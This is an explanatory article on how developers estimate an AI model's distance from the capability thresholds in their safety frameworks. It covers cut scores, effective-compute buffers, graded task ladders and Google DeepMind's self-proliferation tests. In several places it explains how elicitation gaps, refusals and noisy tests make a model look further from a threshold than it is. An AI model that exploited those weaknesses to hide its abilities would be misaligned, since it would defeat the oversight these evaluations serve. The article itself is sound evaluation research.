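# Estimating How Far an AI Model Is from a Capability Threshold Written in Words

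## What distance to a written threshold means

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once their models can do certain dangerous things. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which the promise takes effect. Companies usually describe each threshold in a sentence or two. The thresholds mostly cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

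A *distance estimate* is a stated judgement of how far a model is from a capability threshold. Developers need one because safeguards take time to build, and a company that waits until a model reaches the threshold will start too late. Some company rules also depend on distance. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it gave no unit for measuring that distance.

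### What one sentence leaves open

Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon is a typical case. A model crosses it if the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

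Anthropic illustrates "a basic technical background" with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. That description fits both a biology graduate who spent two summers culturing cells and a statistics graduate who has never used a pipette. The same model might get the biologist to a working result but leave the statistician stuck at the first contaminated sample. Because the wording also covers groups, a tester has to decide whether five statisticians and one biologist still count as novices.

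Whether a model helps "significantly" depends on how the help is measured and what it is compared with. *Uplift* is the improvement in a person's success at a task when they have the model, compared with a control group. If 2 novices in 100 succeed without the model and 4 in 100 succeed with it, the model has doubled their chances but raised them by only two percentage points. Uplift also depends on which tools the control group may use. OpenAI's corresponding threshold, called High, measures help against the tools available in 2021, but Anthropic's sentence has no such baseline. A new model may show little uplift over a control group that can use last year's chatbots, even if it could show large uplift over a group limited to 2021 tools.

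OpenAI defines a severe harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to that definition. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people and did little other damage would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

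Anthropic has conceded much of this. As Anterola and colleagues record, it wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), which reports the model's safety tests, that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", referring to the threshold for known weapons. It also wrote that many existing models had already crossed its higher threshold, for help with novel weapons, if that threshold was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk it cared about. In May 2026 Anthropic revised that threshold's wording.

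OpenAI's wording may change too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds. In late October OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 text, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Rewording a threshold can increase or decrease a model's distance from it, even if the model hasn't changed.

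### Three obstacles between the sentence and a test

Even if a company settled its wording, it would still have to find out whether a model meets the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), names three obstacles to doing this.

The first difficulty is that written thresholds are abstract. One example is a threshold for helping an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. Before anyone can design a test for it, someone must quantify "meaningfully" and list the weapons in scope. That takes extensive threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, by what steps, and with what damage.

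The second obstacle is that nobody can run the dangerous activity from end to end, for ethical and cost reasons. A developer cannot have amateurs try to build a pathogen with a chatbot's help, for example. It instead uses a *proxy task*, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one and that testers can score. Shah and colleagues list several kinds: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that a human grades, practical tasks that the model attempts with software tools, and trials that measure how much the model helps human participants. They would like tests to register gradual improvement as well as pass and fail. A *task ladder*, which is a set of proxy tasks ordered from easy to hard, can do this.

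Proxies cover the real activity unevenly. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and find that most existing tests concentrate on the planning stage and part of the enhancement stage. Formulation and delivery have no agreed tests for AI. A low score may also mean that testers put too little effort into *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers raised a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. They regard how much effort to put into elicitation as an open question.

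Finally, developers cannot test constantly, so a model may gain ability in the weeks between rounds of tests. Developers usually leave a *safety buffer*, a gap below the capability threshold meant to keep a model from crossing it before the next round. They then look for a test result that would show the model is one buffer away from the threshold. A test result set below the capability threshold to trigger closer assessment is called an *alert threshold*. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds for cyberattack skills.

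### Four units of distance

Four units are in use for measuring distance to a threshold. The simplest is points on a test. If a model scores 70% and the threshold is 85%, the distance is 15 points. Some tests use a more meaningful scale than percentages. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so the distance is in hours of work.

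*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that a more efficient method counts as more compute. A developer that doubles its computing power and also halves the amount its method needs has multiplied effective compute by four. Anthropic has measured its safety buffer this way. A developer knows the figure before training has finished, when it may have no test results. But *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls raw compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter, since algorithmic progress has made it possible to build high-risk systems with less compute than people once believed. Adjusting for algorithms fixes part of this problem, but a developer still can't use effective compute to predict which abilities the next fourfold increase will bring.

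Planners want the distance in months, because hiring security staff and building misuse filters take months. But months are also the unit most sensitive to changes in the pace of progress. A fourfold buffer in effective compute lasts twelve months if effective compute grows fourfold a year, but only six if growth speeds up to sixteenfold a year.

The fourth unit is the probability of harm, or expected harm. Anterola and colleagues compute expected harm for each route of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a success. This unit is the most closely tied to the reason for having thresholds, but it is also the hardest to estimate. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support a number and gave N and h no values. Where data are missing, researchers can use *expert elicitation*,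 a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates.

Fifteen points on a knowledge test can be a large step in one unit and a small one in another. In the simplest version of the biological model, every stage of an attack must succeed, so P is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose a would-be attacker has an even chance of getting the planning right, and a model raises that to certainty. Scores on planning questions may have risen to the top of the scale, but P has only doubled, and it is still tiny if the laboratory stages stay very hard.

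### From a score to a cut score

If one model scores 55% on a test and another scores 70%, the scores rank the second model higher, but they don't show where "significantly help" begins. A score of 70% might be well past that point or nowhere near it. To turn the ranking into a distance, someone has to choose a *cut score*, the score they take to correspond to the threshold. That choice is a judgement about what people who score at that level could actually do. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as a question that was still open.

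OpenAI uses indicative cut scores for biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the results for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model scored 78.3%, below the indicative line of 80% for High capability. It refused 9.4% of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to estimate ability that safety training might hide, the score was 85.0%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, has the same underlying weights but refuses more often, and it scored 63.3%.

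So the same weights scored 16.7 points below the line, 1.7 points below it or 5 points above it, depending on how readily the model answered and how the testers scored its refusals. OpenAI kept the High classification because the adjusted results passed the indicative lines on three of four tests. It also cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess a model's capacity to cause biological harm, which is a reason to treat even a published cut score as a guide.

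### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate depends on the cut score. A developer runs the same test on two successive models. The first scores 55%, and the second, six months later, scores 70%. The developer has set the cut score at 85% and wants to know how many months remain before a model reaches it.

The quickest way to estimate the distance is to extend a straight line. The score rose 15 points in six months and has another 15 to go, so the estimate is six months. But the same line reaches 100% after a year and an impossible 105% two months later.

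A log-odds scale avoids this. The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. As a score nears 100%, each further point requires a larger gain in log-odds, which fits a test whose last questions are the hardest. Here 55% becomes 0.20, 70% becomes 0.85 and 85% becomes 1.73. The models gained 0.65 in six months, or about 0.108 a month. The remaining 0.89 would take a little over eight months at that pace.

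Now move the cut score by ten points in either direction:

| Cut score | Months to go, straight line | Months to go, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 2 |
| 85% | 6 | 8 |
| 95% | 10 | 19 |

At the original cut score of 75%, the choice of curve changes the estimate by two months. Raising the cut score to 95% adds 8 months on the straight line and about 17 on the log-odds scale, bringing the estimates to 10 and 19 months. The choice of curve therefore matters when the cut score is high. A developer with a longer run of past scores can check which curve fits them better, but past scores can't show where the threshold lies on the test.

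### Margins, buffers and ruling out

The example also treated both scores as exact. On a test of 100 questions, chance can easily shift a score by five points. If the second model's true level was 65%, the straight line gives twelve months to go instead of six, and if its true level was 75%, three months. Real tests can be noisier. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

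A *safety margin* is an allowance for error of this kind, in the tests and in the threat models behind them. It differs from a safety buffer, which allows for progress between tests. On the straight line in the example, the score rises 2.5 points a month, so a developer that tests every three months needs a buffer of 7.5 points. If it also allows five points for error, its alert threshold should be 72.5%, and the model at 70% is one month short of it. The developer could cut the buffer to 2.5 points by testing monthly, or reduce the margin by using a longer and better test.

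Developers often try to show only that some distance to the threshold remains, without measuring it. *Ruling out* means showing with enough confidence that a model is below a threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers do this, starting with the evidence that is easiest to gather. They may show that a new model does worse on relevant benchmarks than an older one already judged safe. If they can't, they test whether the model can remove a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of the attack, with and without the model. Being close to the threshold justifies the more demanding tests.

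When ruling out fails, the developer's tests can no longer show that the model is safely below the threshold, but they don't show that it is above. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes this situation. The company's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Some models had clearly "approached" its thresholds, and Anthropic remained uncertain whether they had "passed" them, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

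OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in 2025, treating it as High in biology while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, so a company's conclusion can change even when the model does not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes such a change for cyberattack ability. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, the company went from saying that Astra might reach its Critical threshold to saying that Astra meets it.

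## Anthropic's buffer measured in effective compute

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic said its models should stay a factor of six in effective compute below a capability threshold. It dropped that number in October 2024, and since February 2026 it has not used effective compute to decide when to assess a model.

### How the sixfold buffer worked

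Under version 1.0, Anthropic committed to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold, including during a training run. It also promised tests every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It aimed to set its alert thresholds low enough that a model that had just reached one would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold.

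Suppose a model falls just short of an alert threshold and is slightly more than a factor of six in effective compute from the capability threshold. Anthropic could then train with up to four times the effective compute before testing again. The new model might be only a factor of 1.5 short of the capability threshold, since 6 / 4 = 1.5. Anthropic left this margin so that training could continue during testing.

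Each round of tests therefore gave a coarse estimate of distance. A model that didn't reach the alert threshold was more than sixfold away in effective compute, but the test couldn't show whether it was seven times or seven hundred times away.

The rule about testing during training matters because a single run can increase effective compute many times over. Suppose a 100-day run at constant speed will end with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. It reaches the fourfold mark on day 25 and the sixfold mark on day 37 or 38, so testers have about twelve days to finish. A developer that waited for the run to end would first test the model at sixteenfold. Anthropic acknowledged that a model tested mid-run may look weaker than it will be, because it has not yet had all its fine-tuning. The company said it would do some fine-tuning mid-run before testing and rely on the buffer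 to cover the rest.

Anthropic committed to pausing training and investigating if a model reached an alert threshold before the stronger safeguards were ready. If it found that the tests were too cautious, with a buffer larger than sixfold, it could write new ones. If the model really was close to the capability threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already crossed that threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

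Anthropic also expected the buffer to serve as a safety margin for its own testing mistakes. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, the buffer meant Anthropic would usually not have to withdraw it.

### Placing the alert threshold

To keep a sixfold gap in effective compute, Anthropic had to know what score a model would get when it was that far from the capability threshold. To test autonomous ability, it planned tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours and listed five placeholders, including adding an administration page to an open-source web package. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the alert threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. The one-in-ten rule was cautious, because a model with a 10% chance on each try would pass a task about 65% of the time.

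Anthropic wrote that it chose the 50% figure to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation linking 50% to a factor of six. In the main text, it also defined the autonomy capability threshold as a 50% success rate on the same tasks. Read literally, this left no gap between the buffer's 50% figure and the threshold.

The missing calculation would need the pass rate at the capability threshold and how much that rate changes with effective compute. As an invented example, suppose a model at the threshold passes 80% of the tasks, and each fourfold increase in effective compute adds 1 to the log-odds of passing. A sixfold increase then adds ln 6 / ln 4 = 1.29. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so a model sixfold below the threshold has log-odds of 0.10 and passes about 52% of the tasks. In this case a 50% alert threshold is about right.

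If each fourfold increase in effective compute instead adds 2 to the log-odds of passing, the model sixfold below the capability threshold passes only 23% of the tasks. An alert set at 50% would then go off much too late, when the model was less than threefold below the capability threshold. A developer can estimate the slope by testing older and smaller models on the same tasks, but the 80% cut score would still be a judgement.

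### Measuring effective compute

In version 1.0, Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute with a measure such as cross-entropy loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. The developer trains several models of different sizes with an old method and plots their loss against compute. It then finds the amount of compute at which that curve reaches the new model's loss. If the new model used 10 units of compute but matches an old-style model trained with 40, its effective compute is 40 units.

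Loss on ordinary text does not reflect every improvement made after the main phase of training. A model that learns to use a web browser may become far more useful without predicting text any better. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring such gains in the same unit. Their *compute-equivalent gain* is the extra training compute that would have improved a benchmark score by the same amount.

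Suppose a model trained with 10 units of compute scores 40% on a benchmark, and a larger model trained the same way with 50 units scores 55%. If the smaller model scores 55% once it has a browser, the browser raises its score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. If it scores 47.5% with the browser, a developer can interpolate on a logarithmic scale of compute and estimate that the browser is equivalent to about 2.2 times the training compute.

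Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of techniques: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from published results rather than new experiments, and each applies only to the benchmarks on which the technique was tested. A technique worth a twentyfold increase on mathematics problems may not help with laboratory planning at all.

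Even so, the figures are large compared with a sixfold buffer. If a model tested just below the alert threshold, and a technique discovered later increased its effective compute fivefold, it would be a factor of about 1.2 below the capability threshold. A twentyfold technique would take it well past that threshold.

### From multiples to months

A buffer of size B lasts 12 × ln B / ln G months if effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple its effect each year, G is 15 and a fourfold buffer lasts about six months.

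The algorithmic factor is the weak point because Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives it an uncertainty range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The table shows how this range affects Anthropic's two multiples.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a 4x increase | Time for a 6x increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5x | 10 months | 13 months |
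| 3x | 15x | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50x | 250x | 3 months | 4 months |

Uncertainty about algorithms is enough by itself to make the longest estimate more than three times the shortest. Post-training gains shorten all the times in the table. In the middle row, a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in effective compute would leave a factor of only 1.2, which would last less than a month.

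These figures are also yearly averages, but compute arrives in bursts. In the 100-day run described above, effective compute grows fourfold in the two and a half months between day 25 and day 100. A security team can use the estimates in months to judge roughly when to expect trouble, but someone still has to watch the multiple during each run.

### Changes to the rule, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The changes to its testing rules came in two steps.

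| Versions | Effective from | When Anthropic assesses a model | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6x |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | At 4x in effective compute, or after 6 months of post-training gains | No number; the model must be "sufficiently" far below |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, plus an analysis of any "significantly more capable" model it releases | None |

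In version 2.0, Anthropic split testing into two stages. It first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that standard if its effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up. Anthropic then ran a full assessment of any model that met the standard, which it hoped to finish within about a month.

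During that assessment, Anthropic had to argue that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Staff also had to informally forecast how much scores would rise before the next round of tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than another fourfold increase in effective compute.

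Anthropic gave two reasons in the policy's list of changes. It wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer", and it had found that a three-month schedule pushed teams to test often when they would have done better to test thoroughly and improve their methods. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

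Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in version 2.2 (May 2025) and used effective compute in one more rule. If it had a model that needed security it could not yet provide, it would pause training on any other model with at least as much effective compute. That rule had no buffer, since training could continue until the other model reached the first model's level.

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced the fourfold trigger with Risk Reports, which describe the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. It also promised a separate discussion whenever it released a model between reports that was "significantly more capable" than those in the latest one, but it gave no figure for "significantly". It wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Version 3.4, effective since 8 July 2026, keeps this approach. In each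 Risk Report, Anthropic discusses whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold, but it has not committed to estimating how far models that have not crossed one are from doing so.

Effective compute still appears in a footnote of version 3.4, where Anthropic explains what doubling the pace of AI progress means for its threshold on automated AI research. In the example, a 3x increase in compute and a 3x gain in algorithms produce a 9x "effective scaleup" in a year, and doubling the pace raises that to 81x. A fourfold buffer would last about seven and a half months at the first rate and less than four at the second.

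Google DeepMind adopted a similar rule in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), aiming to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It said its early-warning tests would leave an adequate buffer but did not say how large. By Anthropic's logic, the buffer would have to be more than sixfold, because it must exceed the growth allowed between tests. In the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023), OpenAI planned to test more often, whenever effective compute had more than doubled. That takes about three months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

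### Three assumptions behind the unit

A buffer in effective compute is useful only if dangerous capabilities rise smoothly as effective compute increases. In its first-year review, Anthropic argued that relying on rough predictions carried little risk at the time, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It said it might need quantitative predictions later.

Smooth progress on single steps can produce a sharp rise in success on a long task. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model's success rate on each step goes from 80% to 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task goes from 11% to 35% to 60%. A tester who saw only the first result might think the model was far from useful. Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks concern long tasks of this kind, so a developer has more reason to trust the buffer if it also tracks success on each step.

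The second assumption is that a developer can measure effective compute. In version 2.0, Anthropic planned to track it on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. The choice of weights can determine whether a full assessment is due. Suppose a new model shows an eightfold increase in effective compute on coding data and a twofold increase on science data, and the two are averaged on a logarithmic scale. With equal weights, the increase is fourfold and a full assessment is due. If coding gets only a quarter of the weight, the increase is 2.8-fold and no full assessment is due. An outsider checking the result would need both the weights and the loss curves.

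Third, the gains have to be measurable in effective compute, and many recent ones aren't. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, mostly happens after the main phase of training. Anthropic's 2024 definition compared models at the end of that phase, so gains from reinforcement learning fell under its six-month criterion instead. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for such gains, but this treats six months of heavy reinforcement learning the same as six months of minor adjustments.

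Davidson and colleagues' conversion could help only if a large enough model trained the old way would reach the same score. If reinforcement learning teaches a skill that models trained the old way don't gain at any affordable size, the old curve has no point to compare with, and the compute equivalent is undefined.

Longer reasoning at run time is even harder to account for in a buffer measured in effective compute, because it uses no training compute. The same weights may fail a task with a small budget and pass it with a large one, so the model's distance from the threshold depends on how much the tester, or an attacker, is willing to spend. In 2023, Anthropic set such a budget for its autonomy tests, capping spending at about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. A developer could test at several budgets and report a distance for each, but a buffer defined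 by training compute doesn't include the run-time budget.

### The case for a fixed number

Despite these problems, fixing a number in advance makes lapses easier to identify. In its first-year review, Anthropic reported that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that tests in one domain had not been built around the sixfold buffer. Neither would have counted as a breach if the rule had been to test "regularly" and keep models "sufficiently" far from the threshold. Anthropic also disclosed that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

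With a compute-based rule, a developer can also schedule its tests, and warn the people building safeguards, before a run starts.

But a precise number can make the company seem to know more than it does. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made a broader version of this point about the 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI valued the transparency of the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

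That argument is stronger against the buffer than against the testing interval. A sixfold buffer required Anthropic to know where the capability threshold lay on its tests, which it could not establish, whereas testing at every fourfold increase only required comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic evidently found the interval workable for longer, since it kept testing at that interval for 16 months after giving up the buffer.

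A trigger set by a multiple of effective compute brings tests closer together as progress speeds up, whereas the replacement schedules Risk Reports every six months. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows about 3.9-fold in six months, almost the same as the old interval. If it grows 250-fold a year, the top of the range above, it grows nearly sixteenfold in six months. Between reports, Anthropic depends on its own judgement that a new model is "significantly more capable" to catch a jump.

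## Reading a capability level from graded tasks

Anthropic's buffer failed partly because nobody knew what score to expect from a model six times short of a threshold. In another approach, a developer builds a ladder of increasingly difficult tasks, finds how far up a model can get, and compares that point with the threshold. Shah and colleagues describe the aim as mapping each threshold to a measurable score, then preparing safeguards on a timetable based on forecasts of when a model will reach it.

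Several groups have published methods for parts of this problem. Irregular, an AI security company, estimates a model's capability level from a curve of test results. Google DeepMind has measured how much human help a model needs to finish a task it fails alone. Three academics have worked out how late a warning comes when the graded tasks skip some difficulty levels. Researchers have also applied statistical models from educational testing to AI systems, most recently to measure security skills and hazardous knowledge.

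### The success-difficulty curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets out the simplest method. Testers sort tasks into difficulty levels and run each task several times, because AI systems perform inconsistently. They then plot the success rate against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops at middle difficulties and ends near zero. To get a single number, the testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate.

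Suppose a model gets these results:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 80% | 35% | 12% | 0% |

The curve falls from 12% at level 4 to 0% at level 5, so a straight line between those points crosses 10% a sixth of the way along, at level 4.2. With a 50% cutoff, the reading is level 2.7, because the curve falls from 80% at level 2 to 35% at level 3 and the line crosses 50% two-thirds of the way along.

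The right cut depends on the attacker. An attacker who can try a level-4 task 20 times unnoticed, with a 12% chance of success each time, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so a low cut suits that case. A higher cut makes more sense if the first failure would alert the defenders, because the attacker then has only the 12% chance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses 10% in an example where an AI system writes code that spreads through a network and does damage such as wiping a server. It also recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test. If they wait for the results, they can choose the cut that gives the answer they want. In the example above, the model has already passed a level-4 threshold at a 10% cut but is 1.3 levels short of it at a 50% cut.

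The decimal also makes the reading look more exact than it is. If the 12% came from 6 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%, which would put the 10% crossing anywhere from level 3.9 to level 4.6. Using a decimal also means treating the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from level 3 to level 4, which the testers may never have checked. Time horizons avoid that problem by measuring difficulty in hours of skilled human work.

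Irregular treats this measurement as half of a risk assessment. The other half is threat modelling, which sets the level of ability that becomes worrying. An attack usually has several possible routes, each needing its own combination of skills, and a model poses the risk if it has the skills needed for any one route. Irregular gives the example of an AI agent that attacks large company networks by itself. A model that can only write convincing phishing emails poses little of this risk, but the risk rises sharply if the model also has basic skill at exploiting software flaws and moving through a network.

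This rule gives a way to calculate distance. A model's shortfall on a route is its largest shortfall in any skill the route needs, and its distance from the threshold is its smallest shortfall on any route. Suppose one route needs level 4 at moving through a network and level 5 at exploiting flaws, while another needs level 3 at moving and level 5 at phishing. A model at level 4.2 for moving, 3 for exploiting and 4.5 for phishing is two levels short on the first route, because of exploiting, but only half a level short on the second, because of phishing. Its distance is therefore half a level. An average across the three skills would hide how close the model is on the second route.

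The calculation needs the required levels, and Irregular doesn't supply them. It says threat models should be specific to each organisation, and leaves the mapping from measured levels to risk thresholds for future work. The curve shows the difficulty at which a model's success rate drops, but judging whether level 4.2 is close to "significantly help" still requires someone to decide which level that phrase corresponds to.

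### Bits of expert help

A model could score 0% at level 5 because it makes one mistake near the end of a task or because it cannot start the task at all. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish these cases in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study of the first Gemini models.

One part of the study tested self-proliferation, a model's ability to keep itself running without human oversight or resources. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, an open-source version of these tests released under the name of the UK's former business ministry, BEIS, lists ten tasks, including setting up an email account, installing a language model on a server, creating a Bitcoin wallet, building a product and implementing a research paper.

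The testers first let the model attempt a whole task. If it failed, they broke the task into milestones, which for the Bitcoin wallet were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The model attempted each milestone with the earlier ones already completed, and the testers multiplied the success rates to estimate its chance of completing the whole task. If a model passes three milestones 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the estimate is 1.8%. At that rate, there is an 83% chance that ten attempts at the whole task would all fail, and the testers would learn little from them. Ten attempts at each milestone would probably show that the last one is the main obstacle.

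Multiplying the success rates for each milestone works only if every successful attempt passes through the same milestones in the same order. A model that finds a shortcut, or does the third step before the second, can have a higher success rate than the product. In a safety test, underestimating the success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes the threshold look further away.

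When the model failed a milestone in all ten attempts, the testers used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model produced 16 possible actions, ranked by the probability it assigned them, highest first. A human expert picked one that would make progress, and the model continued from there. The testers measured this help in bits, the unit of information, counting log2(i × (i + 1)) bits for choosing the action at rank i.

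Treating all 16 actions alike would assign log2 16, or 4 bits, to every choice. The rule in the study instead assigns 1 bit to the model's first choice, 2.6 to its second, 4.3 to its fourth and 8.1 to its sixteenth. The number of bits therefore rises the further down the model's ranking the expert had to go to find a good action.

Suppose a milestone takes five steps and the expert picks ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2. The total is 1 + 1 + 3.6 + 1 + 2.6, or 9.2 bits. Six months later, the expert picks a new model's first choice four times and its second choice once, for a total of 6.6 bits. Neither model could finish the milestone alone, but by this measure the second is closer to doing so.

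In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, an undated talk, a Google DeepMind researcher presented this as a way to predict the "time to trigger", meaning when a model that fails a test today will pass it. The hope was that bits would change smoothly enough to plot over time. The researcher said very little work was under way on this question.

One difficulty with the plan is that extending the line in the example gives a forecast that depends on whether the tester chooses zero or five bits as the endpoint. If the help the model needs keeps falling by 2.6 bits every six months, it reaches five bits in less than four months and zero in about 15. But it can never fall below five bits for the milestone, because each step counts as at least one bit even when the model's first choice is always right. The model may well pass unaided before reaching either endpoint.

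The one-bit minimum also makes bits a poor way to compare tasks. A task with 20 trivial steps takes at least 20 bits, while a five-step task that the model fails may take 15. Converting bits into a probability has the same flaw, since five steps that the model always gets right would give a probability of 1 in 32. The bit count also depends on the expert. One expert may accept a mediocre action at rank 1 and need more steps later, while another would use more bits to get a better action at rank 6.

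If even the expert could not get the model through the task, the testers calculated the probability that it would produce a human's written solution word for word. This is only a lower bound on the model's chance of success, because it counts one of many possible solutions.

Bits measure how far a model is from finishing a particular proxy task. They would measure the distance to a threshold only if finishing the task meant reaching the threshold, and the Google DeepMind researcher said it didn't. In the talk, the researcher described the link between tests and threats as "very rough" and the tests as not yet "at threshold". For cyberattacks, the company had plenty of easy hacking challenges and a few harder ones, but lacked the very difficult ones that would justify drastic action if a model solved them. Google DeepMind has since built a task ladder for cyberattack skills with alert thresholds.

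The method is also hard to repeat. Every step needs an expert, and the open-source version prompts a human to approve each action because the agent has unrestricted access to the web. UK Government BEIS later removed expert best-of-N from the collection because it was broken, so researchers who want to plot newer models on the same scale must first repair the code.

### The 2024 forecasts and what followed

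*Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, a blog post (Listwan, 2024), summarises the study's results. The Gemini 1.0 models could exploit simple web vulnerabilities and scan networks, but struggled with hacking that took many steps. They could create email accounts and Bitcoin addresses, but did not complete the more demanding self-proliferation tasks. Persuasion was the most advanced of the four areas, and the models shifted people's beliefs towards wrong answers by about ten percentage points.

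The study also included forecasts of when AI systems would solve the tests. According to Listwan, the combined forecast gave a more than 50% chance that a system would solve all of the company's in-house hacking challenges by the end of 2025. It gave similar odds for half of the self-proliferation tasks by the same date and more than 75% by the end of 2026, with the remaining tasks forecast to be solved between 2026 and 2029. According to the Google DeepMind talk, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, also forecast that some of the company's "critical capability levels", its term for capability thresholds, would be reached in 2025 or 2027.

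Later results mostly fit the pace of these forecasts, though they come from other tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, on AISI's graded cyber tasks, models managed only apprentice-level tasks in 2023 but began completing tasks in 2025 that typically need more than ten years of experience. On software tasks that take a person an hour, success rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Neither trend shows whether a model had solved all of Google DeepMind's challenges by December 2025, or half the self-proliferation tasks.

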